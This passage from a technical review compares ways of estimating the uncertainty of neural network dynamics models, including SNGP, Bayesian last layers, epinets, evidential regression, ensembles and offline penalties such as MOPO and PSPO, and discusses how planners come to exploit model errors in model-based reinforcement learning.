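In two-dimensional toy problems, ensembles had low uncertainty at distant points as long as those points were far from the boundary between the classes. A twelve-layer SNGP network had high uncertainty there, much like an ordinary Gaussian process. Liu and colleagues then trained larger networks on CIFAR-10. The detection scores in this table measure how well the uncertainty separates unfamiliar from familiar images, with 1 being perfect:

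| | Ordinary network | Ensemble of ten | SNGP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 96.0% | 96.6% | 95.9% |
| Detection of house numbers | 0.781 | 0.964 | 0.990 |
| Detection of CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.835 | 0.888 | 0.905 |
| Time per image (milliseconds) | 3.9 | 38.1 | 6.3 |

SNGP also performed better in a language test where a model had to recognise requests that none of its 150 services could handle. It scored 0.880, compared with 0.862 for the ensemble and 0.757 for an ordinary network.

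This is strong evidence that one network can match an ensemble at detecting unfamiliar images without training on any. The margin over the ensemble is less certain, because Liu and colleagues measured uncertainty with a formula they say works better for distance-aware models. On corrupted photographs, the ensemble was more accurate (77.9% against 74.6%).

A more basic objection is that an input's distance from the training data does not determine the network's error there. A network can extrapolate a linear relation correctly far from its data. It can also be wrong very close to its data. For example, a robot's foot may be a millimetre above the ground in the last recorded state, and the dynamics change sharply when it touches the ground. The longer paper on SNGP, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), treats distance from the training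 data and distance from the decision boundary as equally important parts of uncertainty, but dynamics models have no decision boundary and so cannot use the second distance.

### A Bayesian last layer

SNGP requires a new last layer and new training. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, instead take a trained network and, without retraining it, replace each weight in its last layer with a Gaussian distribution centred on the trained value. They use a Laplace approximation, which derives the covariance $\Sigma$ of these weights from the curvature of the loss, so a combination of weights that the data hardly constrain gets a large variance.

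For two classes, let $\phi(x)$ be the last hidden features and $\mu$ the trained weights. The ordinary score $\mu^\top\phi$ becomes

$$z(x)=\frac{\mu^\top\phi(x)}{\sqrt{1+\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,\phi(x)^\top\Sigma\,\phi(x)}} .$$

Far along a ray, the features of a ReLU network grow in proportion to distance. The numerator and the square root grow at the same rate, so the score approaches a limit. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that the limiting confidence is at most $s\big(\|\mu\|/\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}\big)$, where $s(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ and $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$.

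Whether this bound helps depends on $\Sigma$. With $\|\mu\|=2$, the bound is 83% if the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ is 4, but practically 100% if it is 0.01. Rashid and colleagues similarly object that Bayesian networks are not guaranteed to reach the best confidence far from the data.

The experiments gave mixed results. In four two-class tests with noise images enlarged 100-fold, average confidence on the noise fell from at least 98.8% to between 50.6% and 67.5%. Confidence on familiar images also fell, from 96.3% to 76.4% for one pair of CIFAR-10 classes. With all ten CIFAR-10 classes and noise enlarged 2,000-fold, confidence on the noise fell from 98.7% to 17.4%. But for a network trained on handwritten digits, the same treatment left confidence on enlarged noise at 99.9%. A Laplace approximation over all the layers reduced that to 55.6% but took 21.5 seconds to predict the test set,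 compared with 0.9 seconds.

Kristiadi and colleagues trained the network without outliers, but they chose the prior variance of its weights by testing several values on noise images. The variance is only one number, but choosing it this way gives the method an advantage in the tests on enlarged noise. The gain on unfamiliar real images was small. The score for telling CIFAR-10 photographs from images of house numbers rose from 95.8 to 96.4, where 100 is perfect.

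In regression the calculation is simpler, because the variance of the prediction is $\phi^\top\Sigma\phi$ plus the noise variance. The standard deviation from the first term grows roughly in proportion to distance, but it can still be far smaller than the error, as it is for the four-unit pendulum network. If the 12,000 recordings are spread evenly between −1 and 1 radian, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, and the prior is broad, this standard deviation is 0.0017 at 1 radian and 0.011 at 3 radians. The prediction at 3 radians is wrong by 21.5, or nearly 2,000 standard deviations.

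The Gaussian covers only functions that the four hidden units can form, and all of those are straight beyond half a radian. The recordings determine the slope there very precisely, so every plausible function makes nearly the same prediction at 3 radians. Another 12,000 small swings would make the standard deviation even smaller. A real network has many more hidden units and would give a larger standard deviation, but its candidate functions would also be straight beyond the last boundary between regions. SNGP's cosine features can form functions that bend anywhere, so its variance stays large at inputs several length scales from the data.

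### Random variation that training does not remove

Another way to obtain functions that differ beyond the data is to build in the differences deliberately. In *Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) give the network a randomly drawn second input $z$, called an epistemic index. If the prediction for $x$ changes with $z$, more data could resolve the uncertainty. Any uncertainty that remains when the prediction is the same for every $z$ is noise.

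By this definition, an ensemble also counts as one network. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023), which builds reinforcement learning agents on the idea, writes an ensemble of $K$ networks as a single function in which $z$ is a random number from 1 to $K$ that selects a member. The claim to have replaced the ensemble therefore depends on the particular design. Osband and colleagues propose the epinet, a small addition to an ordinary network $\mu$:

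$$f(x,z)=\mu(x)+\sigma^L\big(\phi(x),z\big)+\sigma^P\big(\phi(x),z\big).$$

The prior network $\sigma^P$ has fixed random weights, and the learnable part $\sigma^L$ starts near zero. At recorded inputs, training adjusts $\mu$ and $\sigma^L$ until their sum with $\sigma^P$ fits the data for every likely $z$, which cancels the random part. Training doesn't enforce this cancellation at other inputs, so some of the variation across $z$ remains there. Separately trained networks disagree for the same reason.

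Suppose the prior network for the pendulum adds $z\,c\,\max(0,\theta-2)$, where $z$ has a standard deviation of 1 and $c$ is a constant. This term is zero on all the recorded swings, so cancelling it would not reduce the training error. At 3 radians it gives the prediction a standard deviation of $c$. The engineer gets a warning beyond 2 radians, but sets its size by choosing $c$, as with the prior variance of a Gaussian process. Osband and colleagues acknowledge that the design and scaling of the prior network are essential for good performance.

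They judge the method by joint predictions, which assign probabilities to the labels of several inputs at once. Predicting pairs of outcomes for one input is a special case. They prove that accurate single predictions can lead to decisions no better than random guessing, while accurate joint predictions lead to nearly optimal decisions.

"Epistemic Neural Networks" describes adding an epinet with 50 hidden units to a frozen network trained on ImageNet. The combined model made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, although it had fewer parameters than two of them. Its joint predictions were also better than SNGP's, and its accuracy on single images hardly changed. On synthetic classification problems, an epinet again outperformed an ensemble of 100 networks.

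These are large gains for little extra computation. However, joint loss on inputs like those in training shows how well a network separates noise from ignorance, and gives little information about its behaviour far from the training data. The epinet also contains a small ensemble. In the ImageNet test, the prior network included several small random networks that processed the image directly, though they needed no training.

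An epinet would save less computation in a dynamics model than it does on single inputs. For a single input, the large network runs once and only the epinet runs again for each value of $z$. But after the first step of a rollout, different values of $z$ lead to different predicted states, and the large network must run on each one. Training would still take much less computation than training an ensemble, but planning might not. Osband and colleagues tested only classification.

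### Evidential outputs

Deep evidential regression, which Amini and colleagues proposed in 2020, is more directly suited to dynamics because it predicts continuous quantities. The network outputs four numbers, $m$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, that describe a distribution over the mean and the variance of the outcome. The prediction is $m$, and the two kinds of uncertainty are

$$\text{noise}=\frac{\beta}{\alpha-1},\qquad \text{ignorance}=\frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)} .$$

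The number $\nu$ acts like a count of earlier observations, so a larger $\nu$ means less ignorance. One network produces all the outputs in a single pass, without using outliers or sampling.

$\nu$ is difficult to learn. The main part of the loss is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded outcome under a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than a Gaussian. For a given $\alpha$, the width of this distribution depends on $\beta$ and $\nu$ only through $\beta(1+1/\nu)$, so the likelihood determines the sum of noise and ignorance but not how much each contributes. For example, if $\alpha=3$ and the total variance is 0.01, half of the variance counts as ignorance when $\nu=1$ and $\beta=0.01$, but only 1% does when $\nu=99$ and $\beta=0.0198$, even though the likelihood of any dataset is the same in both cases.

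A second term in the loss, $\lambda\,|y-m|\,(2\nu+\alpha)$, then determines how the model divides uncertainty between noise and ignorance. It penalises high $\nu$ in proportion to the prediction error. On a noisy system every prediction is slightly wrong, so this term pushes the model towards reporting noise as ignorance, even at an angle the pendulum has passed thousands of times. Because the penalty grows with the error, $\nu$ may still rank recorded inputs by how hard they are to predict.

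Bengs and colleagues used a different argument to reach a related conclusion, proving that an honest report of uncertainty can incur a higher loss than a dishonest one. Neither criticism involves unfamiliar inputs, for which the equal-loss argument applies to all four outputs.

### Value estimates over different horizons

Many reinforcement learning agents already contain a second source of information about their dynamics model. A value function $\hat v(s)$ estimates the total future reward from a state, with later rewards counting for less. Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, combine the two. They run the model forward for $k$ steps, add up the predicted rewards $\hat r_i$, and use the value function for everything after that:

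$$\hat v^k(s)=\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\gamma^i\,\hat r_i+\gamma^k\,\hat v(\hat s_k).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, slightly below 1. If the model and the value function were both exact, the result would be the same for every $k$. Filos and colleagues therefore use the standard deviation across $k=0,\dots,n$ as a measure of ignorance. This measure requires only one model and one value function, and it doesn't need unfamiliar examples.

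Their tests involve learned dynamics. In a 5×5 grid, they left one cell out of the training data, and the estimates disagreed more there than in visited cells. They then trained an agent on five video games with computer-generated levels. Its estimates agreed closely on the training levels and less well on new ones, and the gap narrowed as they added training levels. One would expect this pattern from epistemic uncertainty, which should fall with more relevant data.

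They also modified a task in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to walk from images. They set all rewards below a threshold to zero, which makes early progress hard to detect, and added the standard deviation to the planner's objective so that it would seek out uncertain states. The base agent was Dreamer, which learns a world model. The table gives the average return over three runs, with standard errors (the maximum is 1,000):

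| Method | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | 570 ± 60 | 80 ± 50 |
| Planning with the average over horizons | 690 ± 70 | 210 ± 60 |
| Spread across separate models | 730 ± 40 | 210 ± 60 |
| Spread across separate value functions | 980 ± 10 | 280 ± 50 |
| Spread across horizons | 1000 ± 0 | 330 ± 70 |

At the lower threshold, the spread across horizons clearly helped more than averaging alone, and it did as well as the separately trained value functions. At the higher threshold, the differences between the planning methods are about as large as their standard errors. Filos and colleagues say they did not aim to show that their method beats explicit ensembles, and three runs per method would be weak evidence for that.

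The model and the value function can agree and both be wrong. When the horizon is short, they can also disagree widely and still produce similar estimates. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that a pendulum at rest at 3 radians stays there and earns a reward of 1 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, that implies a value of 100. If the value function gives 20, the estimates that use zero to five model steps rise from 20 to 23.9. Their standard deviation is only 1.3, although the two components differ by 80.

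If the value function is trained on the model's own rollouts, as Dreamer's is, it will also come to output 100. The standard deviation is then zero, although the real pendulum would fall. Filos and colleagues reply that training on real data keeps the model and the value function from converging on the same error. That holds where real data exist, but there are none at 3 radians.

The walking task rewarded the agent for seeking uncertain states, but a planner would have to avoid them to prevent model exploitation. Filos and colleagues tested avoidance only in the 5×5 grid, where they raised the randomness of the moves from 0.1 to 0.5 after training. The policy that avoided inconsistency still worked after the change.

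## Simulated control experiments

A planner chooses the plan with the highest predicted return, so even rare prediction errors can determine which plan it chooses. The effect is strongest for plans that reach states far from the training data, where the errors are largest.

### How a planner selects errors

In a hypothetical example, a planner compares 1,000 plans that all have a true value of 0. The model's estimate for each plan is this true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero. The errors have a standard deviation of 1 for the 900 plans that stay near the training data and 10 for the 100 plans that leave it.

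The highest of 900 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.2, so the best familiar plan appears to be worth about 3.2. The highest of 100 draws averages about 2.5, but prediction errors are ten times as large for unfamiliar plans, so the best of those appears to be worth about 25. The planner therefore almost always chooses an unfamiliar plan, although only one plan in ten is unfamiliar. If the unfamiliar plans were truly worth −5, perhaps because the robot tends to fall over, the best of them would still appear to be worth about 20 and the planner would still choose it.

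If a planner had the two spreads, it could subtract three standard deviations from each plan's estimate. The best familiar plan would then score about 0.2 and the best unfamiliar one about −5, and the planner would choose a familiar plan about 88% of the time. A deterministic network doesn't provide the spreads. A single error estimate for the whole model wouldn't help, because subtracting the same number from every plan's estimate doesn't change their ranking.

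The correction also has to be large enough. With only two standard deviations subtracted, the best unfamiliar plan still beats the best familiar one by 5 to 1.2. The more plans a planner compares, the larger the penalty it needs. With 100,000 plans in the same proportions, subtracting three standard deviations is no longer enough, and the best unfamiliar plan leads by about 8.5 to 1.4. The penalty also fails if the estimated spread is too small. If the networks in an ensemble share most of their errors and disagree by only 3 where the true spread is 10, the best unfamiliar plan still scores 16 with three standard deviations subtracted.

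Practical planners often search more effectively than random shooting. Chua and colleagues used the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly draws new action sequences from a distribution fitted to the best ones so far. In a half-cheetah test that gave both methods 2,500 samples and used the simulator itself as the model, the cross-entropy method earned much more reward than random shooting. A more effective search finds better actions when the model is exact, but when the model is learned, it is also better at finding errors that raise the predicted return.

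### Errors along a rollout

The planner estimates a plan's reward from a rollout, so prediction errors add up. If each prediction adds an error of 0.01 and the dynamics multiply existing errors by 1.1 at each step, the total error after twenty steps is 0.57, compared with 0.2 without that growth. Far from the training data, each prediction adds a larger error, so the errors of plans that go there vary widely, and the planner selects the plans whose errors happen to raise their estimated reward.

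Frauenknecht and colleagues give a bound on the resulting overestimate. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that chooses an action in each state. If $\eta(\pi)$ is its true return and $\hat\eta(\pi)$ the return that the model predicts, then

$$\eta(\pi)\ \ge\ \hat\eta(\pi)-C,\qquad C\ \propto\ \delta\,\big(1+2\gamma+3\gamma^2+\dots+(T+1)\gamma^T\big).$$

Here $T$ is the rollout length, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\delta$ is the model's largest one-step error anywhere in $\mathcal E$, the set of states and actions in which the controller uses the model. The one-step error is the total variation distance between the true next-state distribution $p$ and the model's prediction $\hat p$. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event, so it lies between 0 and 1. The multipliers 1, 2, 3 and so on grow because each predicted state carries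 the errors of all the steps before it.

Without discounting, the expression on the right equals $\delta(T+1)(T+2)/2$, which is $21\delta$ for five steps and $231\delta$ for twenty. A rollout four times as long therefore makes the bound eleven times looser. Short rollouts keep $C$ small, but a controller that looks only a few steps ahead can miss later consequences. Frauenknecht and colleagues instead shrink $\mathcal E$ by using the model only where its epistemic uncertainty is below a threshold and ending any rollout that crosses it. They also end a rollout when its accumulated uncertainty crosses a second threshold, since many small uncertainties can add up.

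The bound is of little use for a deterministic network in a deterministic system. Unless a prediction is exactly right, the two distributions have no outcome in common, so their distance is 1 regardless of the size of the error. For other models, computing the distance requires knowing $p$. Frauenknecht and colleagues estimate it from the epistemic uncertainty of an ensemble, assuming that the networks have enough capacity to represent the dynamics and that the ensemble is unbiased within $\mathcal E$. An error shared by all the networks would violate the second assumption without causing any disagreement between them.

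### Four kinds of model on four tasks

Chua and colleagues measured how much the choice of model affects control. They tested it on four simulated tasks: swinging up a cart-pole, reaching for a target with a seven-joint arm, pushing an object with such an arm, and running as a half-cheetah. Each controller began with one trial of random actions. It then alternated between training its model on all the data so far and running another trial, whose transitions it added to the data. This was their overall ranking:

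| Rank | Model | Represents noise | Represents ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ensemble of probabilistic networks | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Single probabilistic network | Yes | No |
| 3 | Ensemble of deterministic networks | No | Yes |
| 4 | Single deterministic network | No | No |

The probabilistic ensemble did best on every task except the cart-pole. The choice of model mattered more than the method used to carry uncertainty through a rollout. These results support the view that a single deterministic network is a poor basis for planning. However, Chua and colleagues describe both the deterministic ensemble and the single probabilistic network as "close seconds", even though the single probabilistic network cannot represent uncertainty caused by a lack of data.

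One likely reason is that these simulators are deterministic, so the network has no real randomness to learn. Its variance output instead reflects its remaining errors on the recorded transitions, as in the sine-fitting test by Seitzer and colleagues. The predicted variance should be larger where the dynamics are hard to fit, such as when a foot strikes the ground. A planner that averages reward over many sampled outcomes is then less likely to rely on a precise landing. This helps protect the planner from model errors where the network fits the data poorly, but not where there is no data.

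Training on data from each trial also helped the weaker models. When a planner exploits an error in the model, the next trial takes the real system into the states where the error occurs and records what happens there. The network then trains on those transitions, so after dozens of trials few of the states the planner favours are still unfamiliar. The ablation is therefore good evidence of how quickly each kind of model supports learning, but weaker evidence of what happens when a model stays far from its data.

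Deterministic models showed a clearer weakness when Chua and colleagues varied the planning horizon on the half-cheetah, with five repeats. These models performed poorly when the horizon was too long, while long horizons did little harm with probabilistic propagation. In a probabilistic rollout, the sampled particles drift apart. Once they have spread over good and bad states, their average reward is about the same for every action sequence, so the distant steps hardly affect the choice of actions. A deterministic rollout predicts one exact state even at the last step, so the reward there counts in full. A single probabilistic network also produces spreading particles, which may be another reason it ranked second.

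In a separate test, the researchers added random noise to the robot's actions, with a standard deviation of up to 20% of the permitted range. The probabilistic ensembles performed better and more consistently than deterministic models. Because the added noise was random, this test shows the value of estimating noise rather than uncertainty due to limited data.

For visual clarity, Chua and colleagues plotted their learning curves as the highest reward seen so far, averaged over ten experiments. Such a curve can never fall, even if the controller fails completely after one good trial. It also makes inconsistent controllers look better. If two controllers both average 50 per trial, with standard deviations of 5 and 20, their best rewards after 100 trials will average about 63 and 100. This is the same selection effect that made the unfamiliar plans look valuable. The researchers describe this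 plotting method for their comparison with other algorithms, while the ablation shows final performance. If the deterministic controller was the less consistent one, the curves would have understated its disadvantage.

### Training a policy inside the model

Model errors can also mislead a program that trains a policy on simulated experience instead of planning again at every step. Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) studied this on six simulated robots in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*. Their program repeatedly collected real data, fitted deterministic networks to it, and improved a policy on rollouts from those networks. When it used a single network on Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, each round of policy training raised the predicted return while the real return fell, which is unusually direct evidence that the policy was exploiting the network's errors.

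The usual safeguards against overfitting did not solve the problem. The researchers tried stopping policy training early by checking the policy on held-out starting states, but the same network predicted the outcomes from those states and made consistent mistakes. They point out that regularisation and cross-validation help a network on states from the same distribution as its data, while policy training moves the policy towards states where data is scarce.

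Kurutach and colleagues' remedy, ME-TRPO, trains several networks that differ only in their starting weights and the order of their training data. It picks one at random for each step of a rollout. During policy training, it also checks what share of the networks predict that the policy is improving, and normally ends the round when that share falls below 70%. Performance improved as the number of networks rose from 1 to 5, 10 and 20, with the largest gains on harder tasks such as the half-cheetah and Ant, a four-legged robot.

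In another test, the program used the mean or median of five networks' predictions at each step instead of picking one network at random. This did not prevent overfitting, and performance on the half-cheetah declined late in training. Averaging several networks is usually more accurate than using one, so accuracy alone cannot explain the benefit of the ensemble. The average is still a single function with fixed errors for the policy to exploit. When the network is picked at random at each step, an error in one network helps the policy less, because a different network may make the next prediction.

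The researchers also tried using the policy's real return, which the simulator could supply, to decide when to end each round. They found that this was not the best check, even though it measured real performance, because it was too cautious and the policy explored too little to collect good data for the model. Moderate exploitation can be useful if the next round of data corrects the errors it reveals.

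### Penalties on fixed datasets

Offline reinforcement learning lacks that correction because a program must learn a policy from a fixed set of transitions, without trying anything on the real system. An error that the policy exploits during training stays in the model until somebody deploys the policy.

*MOPO* (2020) adapts an earlier algorithm, MBPO, to this setting. MBPO trains an ensemble of dynamics models, starts short rollouts at recorded states, and uses the simulated transitions to train a policy and a value function. MOPO also lowers the predicted reward wherever the model appears unreliable. Its justification is another lower bound on the true return, which Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl (2024), in *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning*, write as

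$$\eta(\pi)\ \ge\ \mathbb E_{\pi,\hat p}\big[r(s,a)-\gamma\,|G(s,a)|\big],\qquad G(s,a)=\mathbb E_{s'\sim\hat p}[V(s')]-\mathbb E_{s'\sim p}[V(s')].$$

Here $V$ is the policy's true value function. The term $G$ measures how much the model's error changes the value of the next state. If the model predicts a state worth 50 and the real next state is worth 20, the bound subtracts nearly 30 from the reward. But calculating $G$ requires the true dynamics and the true value function, so MOPO replaces it with an estimate:

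$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,\max_i\|\sigma_i(s,a)\| .$$

The vector $\sigma_i$ contains the standard deviations that network $i$ outputs, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Subtracting three spreads from each plan in the earlier example corresponds to $\lambda=3$.

MOPO trains an ensemble, but this penalty uses the largest of the members' variance outputs rather than the disagreement between them. Ordinary training leaves those outputs unconstrained away from the data. Taking the largest gives some protection, since a single network with a high variance is enough to make the penalty large. A related algorithm, MOReL, does use disagreement. Its penalty is the largest distance between the mean predictions of any two networks, and it ends a rollout when that distance is too large.

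The MOPO paper also reports that MBPO, which uses no penalty, performed "surprisingly well" on fixed datasets compared with methods that learn no dynamics model. This suggests that a policy does not always need an explicit penalty. However, MBPO draws its predictions from an ensemble, so the result is not evidence that a single network would perform well without a penalty.

### How well the penalties track real errors

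*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2022) compared six penalties on the half-cheetah and on Hopper, a one-legged simulated robot. The data came from D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets that includes recordings of random, mediocre and expert policies. In the first test, Lu and colleagues trained an ensemble on one dataset and measured its errors on the others.

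For a harder test, they trained policies inside the model without a penalty and picked the five whose returns the model overestimated most. They then replayed the predicted states and actions in the simulator, one step at a time, to find the model's true errors along those rollouts. The table gives the rank correlation between each penalty and the squared error, where 1 would mean that the penalty ranked all the errors correctly. (The sixth penalty, the total variance, had almost the same rank correlations as the total standard deviation.)

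| Penalty | Half-cheetah, other datasets | Half-cheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other datasets | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest variance output (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest disagreement (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Total standard deviation of the ensemble | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Variance of the networks' log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
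| Divergence of one network from the others | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The total standard deviation combines noise and disagreement, as in the earlier formula for an ensemble's total variance. It did best, but the variance outputs alone came close. So for these tasks, a variance output was often larger where the error was larger, even though the training loss does not require this on unfamiliar data.

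On the half-cheetah, every useful penalty ranked errors less well on rollouts from policies that exploit the model than on the other datasets. Hopper showed no such drop. Lu and colleagues conclude that penalties need to get better at detecting the errors that arise in offline training. With a correlation of 0.6, many large errors still receive small penalties, and a policy can exploit those errors.

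Another test measured whether the penalties track model error or only distance from the data. The total standard deviation scored 0.90 at detecting the largest 10% of errors, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, and 0.79 at detecting the 10% of inputs farthest from the dataset. Some distant inputs had small errors and small penalties because the model had generalised correctly there. This is an advantage for control, since the distance-based methods in the previous section would discourage the policy from entering even these states, where the model is accurate.

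The errors also came in spikes rather than growing steadily along the rollouts, and the predictions often returned to realistic states after a spike. Longer rollouts contained more spikes, but a penalty that detected them made long rollouts usable. MOPO had chosen both the rollout length and the penalty weight from the values 1 and 5. Lu and colleagues tuned these settings for each dataset, along with the type of penalty and the number of networks, and often found very different values. On one Hopper dataset, the best combination was a rollout of 43 steps with a penalty weight of 39.

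The tuned version averaged 65.2 over twelve datasets, compared with 34.2 for MOPO in the same code, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert one. The improvement was statistically significant on nine of the datasets. With a single group of settings for all the datasets and rollouts of twenty steps, the average was still 49.0. The penalty's details can therefore matter as much as having a penalty at all, and a poor result for one ensemble method is weak evidence against ensembles. However, tuning for each dataset is difficult without trying policies on the real system, which an offline method has to avoid.

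Another algorithm, COMBO, builds on MOPO but makes the value function conservative instead of using an uncertainty penalty. It averaged 64.1 on these datasets. Lu and colleagues say it is unclear whether such results reflect poorly calibrated uncertainty, implementation details or a limit of the penalty approach. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats these methods as parts of one framework, in which an engineer can combine MOPO's penalty, MOReL's pessimistic model and COMBO's policy update. Putting them in common code should make it easier to identify which part is responsible for a gain.

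### Sampling models instead of penalising uncertainty

A penalty also has a cost, because it can keep the policy out of unfamiliar states where the model is right. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, therefore dispense with it. Their method, PSPO, trains ten networks and draws simulated transitions from them at random, giving network $T_i$ the probability

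$$P(T_i)\ \propto\ \exp\big[-\beta\,F(T_i)\big].$$

To compute $F(T_i)$, the program takes a batch of state-action pairs and compares the current value estimate for each pair with the reward plus the discounted value of the next state the network predicts. The average squared difference is $F(T_i)$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly it affects the probabilities. PSPO also penalizes the policy by $\alpha D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\mu)$ at each state, where $\mu$ is the policy that generated the dataset. This divergence increases as the policy's choice of actions becomes less like that of $\mu$.

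PSPO averaged 91.2 over eighteen D4RL datasets and scored highest on thirteen. Its strongest competitor averaged 88.2. Lin and colleagues report a p-value of about 0.029 for this difference, but their test statistic of 2.019 gives that value only in a one-sided test. A two-sided test gives about 0.06, so the evidence that PSPO is better than this competitor is modest. The comparison still shows that an offline method can match its strongest competitor without penalizing uncertainty.

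The model's predicted returns were consistently higher than the real ones, yet the real returns rose almost steadily during training. Overestimation is therefore harmful only when it changes the ranking of the plans. If a model overestimates every plan's return by 20, the planner still chooses the right one.

PSPO still limits how far the policy can depart from the data, but it does so by penalizing unfamiliar actions rather than uncertain predictions. Removing this penalty lowered scores on every dataset in the ablation, by between 4.7% and 78.6%. The penalty does not require a dynamics model that estimates its own uncertainty, so in principle it could also protect a policy trained with a single network.

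On the half-cheetah, PSPO weighted its ten networks so unevenly that it was effectively using between 1.3 and 2.0 of them. The weights depend on agreement with the current value estimates, which come partly from the networks' rollouts, so a network could gain weight because its errors match errors in the value function. Lin and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the weights, values and policy converge to a mutually consistent solution, but that solution may not fit the real dynamics. Even so, equal weights gave lower scores on every dataset in the ablation, which suggests that the weighting carries useful information.

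### One model with a smoother value function

*Is Model Ensemble Necessary?* (2023) presents the strongest challenge to ensembles in online learning by questioning why they help. It first confirms the usual ranking. On Humanoid, a simulated human figure, MBPO did much better with seven probabilistic networks than with one network or with seven deterministic ones. The probabilistic ensemble and the single deterministic network had similar mean squared prediction errors, but those errors affected the value function by different amounts.

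An error in the predicted state matters to the policy only through the value assigned to that state. If $V$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then

$$|V(\hat s')-V(s')|\ \le\ L\,\|\hat s'-s'\| .$$

A prediction that misses by 0.1 can change the value by 100 when $L=1000$, but by only 1 when $L=10$. In the Humanoid test, training with the ensemble produced a value function with a much smaller $L$. According to the paper, the ensemble predicts slightly different next states for the same action, and training on all of them smooths the value function.

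If so, one could smooth the value function directly and use a single network. The researchers searched near each training state for the small change in state that altered the value most, then penalised the resulting difference in value. On five simulated robots, with eight runs each, one deterministic network trained this way matched or beat the probabilistic ensemble. On Humanoid, it reached the ensemble's final performance with about 60% as many steps in the environment. On the two robots with reported timings, it took about three-quarters of the ensemble's computing time. Random changes to the states helped far less than changes found by searching.

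This result is good evidence that an ensemble can improve control for reasons other than its uncertainty estimate. This version of MBPO neither penalises nor avoids disagreement between ensemble members, so the ensemble's advantage is weak evidence that the agent needs an estimate of where its model is uncertain. The result also shows that a deterministic network can support strong control when the agent keeps collecting data.

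However, smoothing limits the effect of small errors more than the effect of large ones. The supporting theorem assumes that some available model has a small average error on the training distribution, and the search for harmful changes used a fixed distance of 0.1 from each state. Neither covers a state where the prediction is completely wrong. Making $L$ too small also prevents the value function from representing real differences between states. On an inverted pendulum, the best results came with $L$ between 1,000 and 4,000. The paper acknowledges that using a single model rules out existing ensemble-based uncertainty estimates and that a replacement would need a new design.

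### A single calibrated model on fixed data

Benechehab and colleagues tested a single network where new data cannot correct it. They kept MOPO's reward penalty but changed the dynamics model. Most probabilistic networks predict all the components of the next state at once and treat their errors as independent. An autoregressive model predicts them one after another, and each prediction takes the earlier ones as inputs:

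$$\hat p(s'\mid s,a)=\hat p_1(s'_1\mid s,a)\prod_{j=2}^{d}\hat p_j(s'_j\mid s'_1,\dots,s'_{j-1},s,a).$$

This helps when the components depend on one another. If a state contains both the sine and the cosine of an angle, for example, the sine fixes the cosine up to its sign. For the single models, the penalty was the model's own predicted standard deviation. For the ensemble, the researchers chose the best of three penalties. The scores below are for Hopper, with 90% confidence intervals over three runs:

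| Dataset | Single autoregressive model | Single ordinary network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 31.3 ± 0.4 | 17.5 ± 8.0 | 32.0 ± 0.2 |
| Medium policy | 67.0 ± 5.1 | 33.1 ± 4.8 | 14.1 ± 10.8 |
| Medium policy's training history | 70.6 ± 19.9 | 33.2 ± 1.5 | 29.0 ± 12.9 |
| Medium and expert policies | 64.2 ± 20.4 | not tested | 32.1 ± 0.5 |

A score of about 30 means that Hopper only stands up, and on three of the four datasets only the autoregressive model produced policies that did more than that. It was also the best calibrated model on held-out transitions from those three datasets. For the medium policy, its calibration error was 0.056 and the ensemble's was 0.233, where 0 is perfect. The ensemble overestimated its errors because it added the spread between its members to variances that were already about right.

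On the random dataset, however, the autoregressive model explained only 50% of the variation in states ten steps ahead, while the ensemble explained 94%. Benechehab and colleagues suggest that this gap did not matter because the algorithm that trained the policy learns from single steps.

These results show that a single network's variance output can be a sufficient warning on a fixed dataset, but they cover only one robot. For every model, the researchers also kept the policy with the highest real return seen during training. Choosing this way for every model makes the comparison fair, but it raises all the scores, and an engineer who has only the dataset can't do it. The calibration tests give little information about the variance output far from the data, because they used transitions from the same dataset as the training data and every rollout began at a recorded state.

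The ensemble in this comparison was also weak. Lu and colleagues' tuned ensembles scored 69.3 on the medium dataset, 90.8 on the training history and 105.8 on the combined medium and expert data, though only 12.1 on the random data. The two papers used different versions of the datasets, so these figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that much of the autoregressive model's advantage came from how the ensemble was set up.

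### Failure with an exact model

*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) questions whether errors in the dynamics model are the main problem. When the researchers replaced the learned model with the true dynamics, methods that penalise model uncertainty failed completely on most environments, even though they should have performed at their best with no model errors to correct.

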